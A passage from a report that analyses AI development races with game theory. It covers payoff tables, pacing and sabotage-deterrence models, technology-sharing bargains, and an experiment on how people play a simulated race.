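Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough reassurance. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, so inspectors could check for one without seeing much else. This would ease the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed far less computing power.

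Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same game in three steps. They intend the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes.

| Argument added at each step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race raises the risk of catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
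| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first step lowers P. Besides loss of control, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each follow their instructions. Better technical control would remove only the danger of losing control. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and institutional changes, which take more time than a race allows. A race also weakens safety research, because finding that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

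The second step lowers T. An AI system might dominate rivals many generations behind but not those one generation behind. A trailing state could keep the gap small by stealing the leader's system or could sabotage the leader's data centres.

At this point racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. The case for a stag hunt therefore depends on the last step, which raises R because cooperation would allow joint safety standards and shared research, and could reduce the risk of war. Someone who doubted that rivals would achieve these benefits could accept the earlier steps and still reject the stag hunt.

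The argument would depend less on successful cooperation if the payoffs also included the risk of catastrophe when only one state races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this risk only when both sides race, but a state that races alone can also lose control of its system. If this lowered T by one more point, the third row would already be a stag hunt, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

### If the rival will race anyway

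The best reply from those who favour racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it for them, is that if a rival is racing, most of the danger already exists. Joining the race adds a little to it and greatly reduces the chance of living under the rival's domination. This means that P is higher than S, which is true in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both camps can therefore agree on the payoffs and disagree about how likely the rival is to hold back.

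Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They also argue that the AGI race had not yet begun, citing low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and leading models that anyone could download. This evidence dates from 2025 and can quickly become outdated. If both sides come to believe that the race has started, each has a reason to join it even in a stag hunt.

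*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes another objection from a social media post by Hunter Ash. Ash argues that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, because a side that has lost the race cannot retaliate by building its own system. He also thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

This objection is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma, where restraint depends on the threat of retaliation. It also matters in a stag hunt, because an irreversible loss lowers S, so each side must be more confident that the other will cooperate.

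### How likely catastrophe has to be

The LessWrong post makes the game depend on *p*, the probability that the winner's system causes a catastrophe for everyone. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. If one side builds, its system is safe with probability 1 − *p*, in which case the builder gets W (win) and the other side gets L (loss). Otherwise both get D, the payoff from catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are

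T = (1 − *p*)W + *p*D

R = 0

P = (1 − *p*)(W + L)/2 + *p*D

S = (1 − *p*)L + *p*D.

Building alone stops paying when T falls to 0, which happens at

*p* = W/(W + |D|).

If W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, this crossover is at 10%.

| *p* | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 15% | −0.5 | 0 | −1.35 | −2.2 | Stag hunt | 63% |
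| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | Stag hunt | 11% |

The crossover depends heavily on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If they are equally large, the game is a stag hunt only when *p* is above 50%. If catastrophe is 99 times as large, the threshold falls to 1%. The post treats a ratio of nine as conservative, since catastrophe means losing control of the future and probably extinction. But a leader who hopes that AI will bring a much longer life, or permanent power, may value winning much more, so two people who agree that *p* is 20% can still disagree about which game they are in.

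The post also points out that the crossover does not depend on L, so fear of losing the race cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear can make the stag hunt much harder to solve. With *p* at 20%, changing L from −1 to −5 raises the confidence needed from 44% to 71%. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, the figure is 80%. Advocates of racing who stress how bad losing would be may therefore be right that a cautious government would build, even if they have named the wrong game.

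Setting R at 0 assumes that restraint is permanent and has no downside. If two sides that both put *p* at 20% instead pause until it falls to 5% and then race, R is −0.45. That is still better than racing at once (−1.8) or building alone (−1), so the game remains a stag hunt, but the crossover rises from 10% to 14.5%. If safety researchers need more advanced systems to make progress, *p* may not fall at all during the pause. R would then be −1.8, the same as P, and building would be dominant. The claim that safety research depends on frontier systems is therefore a stronger argument for racing than the claim that losing would be terrible.

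### When the same model gives deadlock or harmony

In a deadlock, P is above 0, meaning each side prefers a race to nobody building. With even odds, this happens only if *p* is low and the gain from winning is larger than the loss from coming second. If L is −0.5 instead of −1, the sides are in deadlock when *p* is below 2.7%. At 1%, for example, T = 0.90, P = 0.16, R = 0 and S = −0.59. This could describe two companies that each expect to remain prosperous if they come second.

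Deadlock can also affect only one side. Suppose L is −1 again, but one state has a 70% chance of winning if both build. With *p* at 3%, the leader's P is 0.12, so it prefers the race to mutual restraint. The trailing state's P is −0.66, and it has prisoner's dilemma preferences. Even though the two states agree about the danger, the trailing state would welcome a treaty that the leader has no reason to sign.

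The game becomes Harmony if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. The basic model assumes that a safe winner can prevent this. Suppose instead that each system has an independent 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous system causes a catastrophe even if it comes second. If both sides build, the chance of catastrophe is 36% instead of 20%, and P drops to −3.24 while S stays at −2.6. A state now does better by holding back even when its rival builds, because the added danger from a second project outweighs the value of a chance to win.

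With these payoffs, harmony begins when *p* is above 11%. That threshold rises to 22% if a dangerous second system causes catastrophe only half the time. If it always causes catastrophe but L is −5, the threshold is 43%, because a state will accept more danger to avoid a worse loss.

The reply that most of the danger exists anyway fails in these cases. The RAND model relies on the same assumption, since the second country to accelerate adds nothing to *c*. Whether a second project adds danger depends partly on the technology. It adds little if a safe system can reliably stop a dangerous one that arrives later. But if dangerous systems are hard to stop, a state cannot justify its own recklessness by pointing to its rival's.

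### When the two sides disagree about the risk

So far both sides have used the same value of *p*. Suppose instead that A estimates *p* at 5% and B estimates it at 20%, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9 for both. Each side calculates its payoffs using its own estimate.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.4, −1 |
| A builds | 0.5, −2.6 | **−0.45, −1.8** |

Suppose A has prisoner's dilemma preferences and B has stag hunt preferences. A builds whatever B does, and B builds because A does, even though B considers its own system very dangerous. Frightening B further would achieve nothing unless B came to prefer holding back even while A builds. A treaty could still benefit both, but only A would be tempted to break it, so inspectors would mainly need to watch A.

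Two sides can also fail to hold back because neither knows that the other agrees about the risk. If both put *p* at 20% but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5%, neither can be more than 40% confident that the other will hold back. Each needs 44% confidence to hold back itself, so both build. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

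A side may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe and the rival's has a 20% chance. The payoffs are then T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −1.05 and S = −2.6, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides instead applied the average risk of 12.5% to every system, it would be a stag hunt. Each side finds building alone more attractive because it trusts its own safety work, and expects losing to be worse because it distrusts its rival's.

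This makes public statements about risk hard to interpret. The LessWrong post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation should be possible by the standards of most people running the leading companies. But an estimate for AI in general doesn't show how risky a developer thinks its own system is, or how much the developer values winning.

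### Whether evidence can change the game

Evidence that raised both sides' estimates of *p* from 5% to 20% would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without sanctions or any change in what either side values. But the same evidence may persuade one government and not another. Suppose AI is either hard to control, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, or easy to control, with a 1% chance. Government A thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is hard to control, and government B thinks there is a 2% chance. Then an accident happens that is four times as likely if AI is hard to control as it is if AI is easy to control.

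| | *p* before the accident | *p* after the accident | Game by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9% | 13% | Stag hunt |
| B | 1.8% | 3.9% | Prisoner's dilemma |

A now needs 74% confidence in B's restraint, and B still intends to build. The accident has changed A's preferences without slowing the race.

Governments also have reason to distrust a rival's warnings, because a rival that wants to win has an incentive to exaggerate the danger to make them hold back. Tests that both sides run together, or results that each can reproduce alone, are harder to dismiss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that there may be no decisive evidence about how hard AGI is to control until developers have built sufficiently capable systems. The evidence that would make restraint easiest could therefore arrive when one side is about to win.

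Safety progress can also change the game. If researchers reduce *p* from 20% to 5% while both sides are racing, each side's payoff rises from −1.8 to −0.45. But if both sides were holding back in a stag hunt, the same reduction turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Without a way to enforce restraint, both sides start building, and each side's payoff falls from 0 to −0.45. To avoid this, they would need inspections and penalties in place before *p* falls below 10%, even though neither side wants to cheat while it is higher.

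## Which policies slow an AI race in models that unfold over time?

Real developers change speed from month to month and watch one another, and safety research advances while they compete, but single-round games leave this out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model such a race between two firms and ask when profit alone would lead both to slow to a safe pace. Other models cover states that gamble because they are behind, trade technology for restraint, or sabotage each other's projects.

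### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents how far safety research and institutions' preparations have advanced, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above this threshold, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

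A firm's profit rises at a rate *α* with each unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller rate *β* with each unit of its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at the rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they face no risk of disaster.

In the simplest version, the hazard has the same value *λ* however far the leading firm is above the threshold. If time is in years, a *λ* of 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate *x* and faces a discount rate *r* and a hazard *λ* is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *x*). From a level start on the threshold, joint pacing is therefore worth 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] to each firm, and joint racing 1/[*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)]. Both firms do at least as well by pacing when

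*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right side is the extra growth that racing brings. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.1, it equals 0.05.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level on the threshold pace together. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to slow down and wait. By waiting, the leader gives up its lead in return for a rival that will also pace.

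Two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, determine which strategies are equilibria. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not, because a firm can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff by racing. Between the cutoffs, both strategies are equilibria, and above the higher one, only pacing is.

These regions resemble three of the two-by-two games, though the comparison is this report's, not Fudenberg and Koh's. Suppose each firm chooses once, at the start, whether to race or pace for ever. With *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15, and the payoffs are as follows.

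| Hazard (*λ*) | T | R | P | S | Game if the choice is final | Equilibrium strategies if firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | Stag hunt | Pacing |

Being able to respond makes restraint easier in the last two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma row, pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside racing, much as restraint does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

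In the stag hunt row, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead can keep the industry on the threshold for a while by pacing, because its rival is still behind and adds no danger. The firm gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.15, and avoids a hazard of 0.20. A firm that had to choose once and for all could not do this, because its rival would soon pass it and create the danger anyway.

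When hazards are low, the ability to respond changes little. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms also discount the future heavily enough and start level on the threshold, they race permanently in every equilibrium, even when they can use promises and threats based on past conduct. This matches the earlier conclusion that reciprocity has no effect in deadlock.

In the middle region, the firms may still race even though both prefer pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that always races, then resumes racing once the rival has caught up. Slowing down yields 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. A loss of only 1.5% is enough to deter the firm from slowing down alone. If the rival instead follows the pacing strategy, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. Each firm lacks confidence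 in how the other will respond, so talks could help without changing any payoff.

An agreement to pace is easier to start before capability has moved far ahead of safety. If both firms are already above the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, and profits do not grow until safety catches up. With the figures in the table, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 1.5 years at a hazard of 0.10 and 2.8 years at 0.20. If safety needs longer than that, firms following the pacing strategy race.

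Two of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions make pacing look easier than it may be. The first is that both firms know where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The second is that the race has no end, whereas the game in Abraham and colleagues' model ends when AGI arrives. A lead therefore brings Fudenberg and Koh's firms higher profit but never final victory. A third assumption has the opposite effect. In a disaster, the firms lose only their own future profits, and they would pace more readily if they also bore some of society's losses.

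### Safety research, patience and hidden progress

Faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces what the firms give up by waiting. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.025 and 0.075. At a hazard of 0.04, pacing becomes possible, and at 0.10, racing is no longer an equilibrium. This result only partly holds when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can, because racing moves the firms above the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

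Some safety research might make an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster without raising the level of capability that developers can handle safely. It would lower *λ* instead of raising *g*. If it cut the hazard from 0.10 to 0.04 and *g* stayed at 0.5, two firms that had been pacing without danger would go back to racing and face a 4% annual risk of disaster. A funder who wants to slow a race therefore has reason to prefer work that lets developers build the next system safely over work that only makes unsafe systems less dangerous.

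Greater patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, because *r* appears in neither. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, patience makes firms more inclined to pace, because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher risks later in the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not bargain over terms, so patience does not delay agreement as it does in Fearon's model.

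Developers often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. In another version of the model, the rival sees new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a lag of *L*. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead. The lag does the same harm as slow detection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Applying Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the figures above gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium.

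| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.06 | 5 months |
| 0.08 | 16 months |
| 0.10 | 2.6 years |
| 0.12 | 4.4 years |
| 0.15 or more | Pacing survives any lag |

Transparency matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for both firms to prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, work inside the company. Such an evaluator makes pacing possible under a wider range of conditions but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

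In this version, a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. If systems can cause harm while a company is still using them internally, a long lag hides risk as well as progress, and the case for inside evaluators is stronger than the table suggests.

### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, a race becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams.

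Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both know that the gap between them is Δ, the trailing team will cut its safety to overtake the leader unless the leader has already cut its own to Δ/*e*. Two equally capable teams therefore both cut their safety to zero. If neither team knows even its own capability, it cannot tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, so it cuts less.

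| Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If they know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Halving the enmity helps in both columns, because a team that is less opposed to its rival winning has less reason to risk a disaster to prevent it.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified the result about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn that they are far apart can be more careful, while those who learn that they are close race harder. Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race less dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory.

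These results are compatible with the case for inside evaluators because the information serves a different purpose in each model. Armstrong's teams make one choice and cannot respond to what others do, so they can use knowledge of the gap only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond, which makes speeding up less attractive. An evaluator could support the second use and limit the first by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how its systems compare with its competitors'.

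### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models states that can deploy a technology before they fully understand it. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, where *e* is below 1, so losing is better than a disaster.

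In a simplified example, a trailing state is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing. Deploying is better when (0.2 + 0.1)*e* is greater than 0.1, that is, when *e* is above one third. If the state is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2%, *e* has to be above five sixths.

The most dangerous laggard is one that hates losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. It may become more cautious if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. When enmity is lower or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard prefers to wait, and the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes.

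This complicates policies meant to hold a rival back, such as the 2022 US limits on semiconductor exports to China, which the draft discusses. By its logic, such limits could reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to try to compete, but increase it if they left China behind, hostile and still able to compete. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that outsiders should manipulate the gap between rivals, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their examples, lower enmity never increases the overall risk.

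They also find that making a technology safer can increase the chance of disaster. In a numerical example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can when each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits, and above 20%, both wait. An improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy instead of waiting. A large enough improvement still lowers the overall risk, and small ones are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed the technology anyway.

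These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, but states that expect the worst of each other may end up in a more dangerous one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, only the more capable firm's position creates risk, so the trailing firm can race without adding danger until it catches up. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether a developer with weaker systems can still cause a disaster by deploying them carelessly.

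### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also offer a laggard something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, models a bargain like the one behind the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their compliance and helps them with civilian programmes.

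In the model, two states gradually accumulate "basic" AI knowledge, which brings immediate benefits. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race starts again.

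The size of the gap can decide whether both sides accept the bargain. In one example, which measures the gap in whole units of knowledge, both accept only when the gap is 2. At 1, the laggard thinks it can win and refuses. At 3 or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Higher stakes can help, because they give the leader more reason to prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader refused at every gap.

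In some cases, paying the laggard works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader only pays, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer compete, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. This is also the main risk of sharing, because the discoveries the leader shares are steps toward transformative AI.

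Stafford and Trager found that some bargains can hold even when monitoring is weak. In one extension of their model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it gains little from this if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are likely and severe. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one at regular intervals. A run of bad luck in the leader's research can end this arrangement, because the laggard cannot tell whether a leader with nothing to share has been unlucky or has cheated.

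The history of the NPT supports part of the argument. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Other states objected to a treaty that left them permanently without the weapons, and the final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But alliances and security guarantees also discouraged proliferation, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

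An AI version would require more of the laggard, which would have to let its rival reach transformative AI first, whereas the nuclear powers already had their weapons in 1968. The bargain could also slow the leader only by removing the pressure of competition. A government that expects the winner to dominate it is unlikely to accept older technology as compensation.

### When regulation helps

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts treated regulation as a choice that depends on risk and on the length of the race. In their model, developers either take safety precautions or move faster without them. Those who skip precautions risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy strategies that have earned more, so those strategies spread. Stafford and Trager object that this approach replaces strategic choice with a kind of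 natural selection.

Suppose a race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Let *p* be the chance that an unsafe developer suffers a setback. As shares of the prize per unit of time, R is 0.5, T is 1.5(1 − *p*), P is half of T, and S is 0. The game names below are again this report's addition.

| Chance of a setback | Game | Effect of requiring precautions |
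|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Leaves both developers worse off |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Leaves both better off |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Helps if unsafe conduct is already common |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Usually unnecessary, because safe conduct tends to spread |

In a long race, the income developers earn along the way matters more. Han and colleagues found that, under some conditions, encouraging more risk-taking in such a race would increase welfare. A rule that suits a two-year race may therefore be wrong for a twenty-year race.

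The first row includes only the developers' own gains and losses. A regulator also has to consider people who would share the harm but not the prize, and might reasonably require precautions that both developers oppose. Han and colleagues report that their pattern also holds when a setback hits everyone in the race, but that case still leaves out the public.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a race by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. If one state tried to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals would disrupt its training runs or damage its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

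A threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing alone. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and successful sabotage leaves a state that races alone with nothing. If the chance of success is above 40%, T falls below R and the game becomes a stag hunt. Unlike a threat to resume racing, sabotage can still work against a rival that has gone too far ahead to catch.

However, the threat has to be believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state planning to race would estimate the chance of sabotage at well below 40%. Better cyberweapons might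 raise that estimate, but a state that fears sabotage can hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

A second difficulty is that a state able to sabotage a racing rival can also sabotage a restrained one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both sides choose sabotage, although mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. For MAIM to deter racing, each state must prefer to leave a restrained rival alone. In Root's game, each prefers to sabotage its rival even if the rival holds back, so neither can protect itself through restraint.

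Root finds that the rivalry becomes even less stable when AGI could produce "wonder weapons" or either side could strike first. Repeating the game also strengthens the incentives to compete, whereas repetition can sustain restraint in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology to others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a shared danger can give rivals a reason to cooperate.

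### Levers and their limits

The entries below hold within the models named and inherit their assumptions.

| Lever | Helps when | Fails or backfires when |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up safety research | It raises the capability that developers can handle safely (Fudenberg and Koh) | Capability is already so far ahead that firms will not wait |
| Making risky systems somewhat safer | Developers would deploy them anyway (Stafford and colleagues) | Fear of disaster was holding developers back |
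| Revealing internal progress | Rivals can respond, and the hazard is high enough for them to prefer pacing (Fudenberg and Koh) | The hazard is too low, or rivals expect each other to race anyway |
| Publishing who is ahead | Rivals turn out to be far apart (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Rivals are close and a small lead decides the race |
| Reducing enmity | Fear of a rival's victory drives corner-cutting (Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues) | The leader shares technology only because it fears losing (Stafford and Trager) |
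| Holding a laggard back | It falls too far behind to gamble (Stafford and colleagues) | It stays capable and strongly fears losing |
| Sharing technology for restraint | The gap is large enough for the laggard to accept and small enough for the leader to keep sharing (Stafford and Trager) | The laggard thinks it can win, or the leader no longer fears it |
| Requiring precautions | Developers prefer mutual safety but gain by cheating (Han and colleagues) | The risk is low and falls only on developers |
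| Threatening sabotage | The threat is credible and spares restrained rivals | Each side gains by sabotaging the other regardless (Root) |

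## How do people and language models play AI race games?

Models of AI races assume that each side works out which choice serves it best and makes it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race when money is at stake. They adapted their rules from the model that Han and colleagues had used to study regulation. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. Participants received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

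### The rules of the race

In each round, both players secretly chose a safe or an unsafe move, then learned each other's choice. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. From round five on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when theirs would end. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

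Each round also gave players a few points. If an unsafe move counts as "arming", the payoffs were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6.

A player who made unsafe moves and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had moved unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind always kept its earnings from the rounds.

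### A deadlock that becomes a stag hunt

The single-round payoffs form a deadlock, which suggests that an agreement to play safe could not help both players.

Over the whole race, two players who always play safe tie, so each gets half the prize and 1 point for each of nine rounds, or 59 points in all. Two players who always play unsafe each get half the prize and 2 points a round, or 68 points, but they keep them only if they avoid a setback. If *p* is the maximum risk, their expected payoff is 68(1 − *p*), which is less than 59 when *p* is above about 13%. Above that level, both players do better if both play safe throughout, even though an unsafe move still has a higher payoff in every round.

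If only one player always plays unsafe, that player wins and has an expected payoff of 121.6(1 − *p*), while the other gets 5.4. The names below follow from the figures of Fernández Domingos and Han, who do not name the resulting games themselves.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
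| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, but none of the three groups played that version. In the two stag hunts, for playing safe to be the better choice, a player needs to be 68% confident that the other will play safe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% confident when it is 90%.

These names apply only if each player must choose one kind of move for the whole race. If A always plays safe and B makes one unsafe move before playing safe, B wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, B's risk of a setback is only 10% and its expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59, so B again has a reason to cheat. Fernández Domingos and Han find that once players can also copy each other's last move, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At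 90%, the only equilibrium strategy among the four they examine is tit-for-tat, which starts safe. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies start with an unsafe move.

Each player can respond in the next round, so the rounds here are already as short as Downs and colleagues recommend. But judging the game by its single-round payoffs still leads to the wrong diagnosis, because those payoffs leave out the prize and the setback, which come at the end. Similarly, two AI companies could appear to be in deadlock if they compared only next quarter's sales, even though both would gain from restraint once they counted the risk of an accident two years later.

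### What people did

From the second round on, participants made unsafe moves 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%. Players had good reason to, since the confidence they needed to justify playing safe fell from 68% to 3%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of reassurance, too, people cooperated much less than the theory predicted.

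The higher rate at 10% is harder to interpret. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant. They had measured attitude to risk beforehand by having people choose among six gambles, and it did not predict unsafe play.

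The rival's last move did predict whether a player moved unsafely. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. People behave similarly in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the result is plausible even though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and leaders are more likely to move unsafely again. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by moving unsafely. The experiment therefore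 only slightly supports the idea in Stafford and colleagues' model that a laggard will gamble to catch up.

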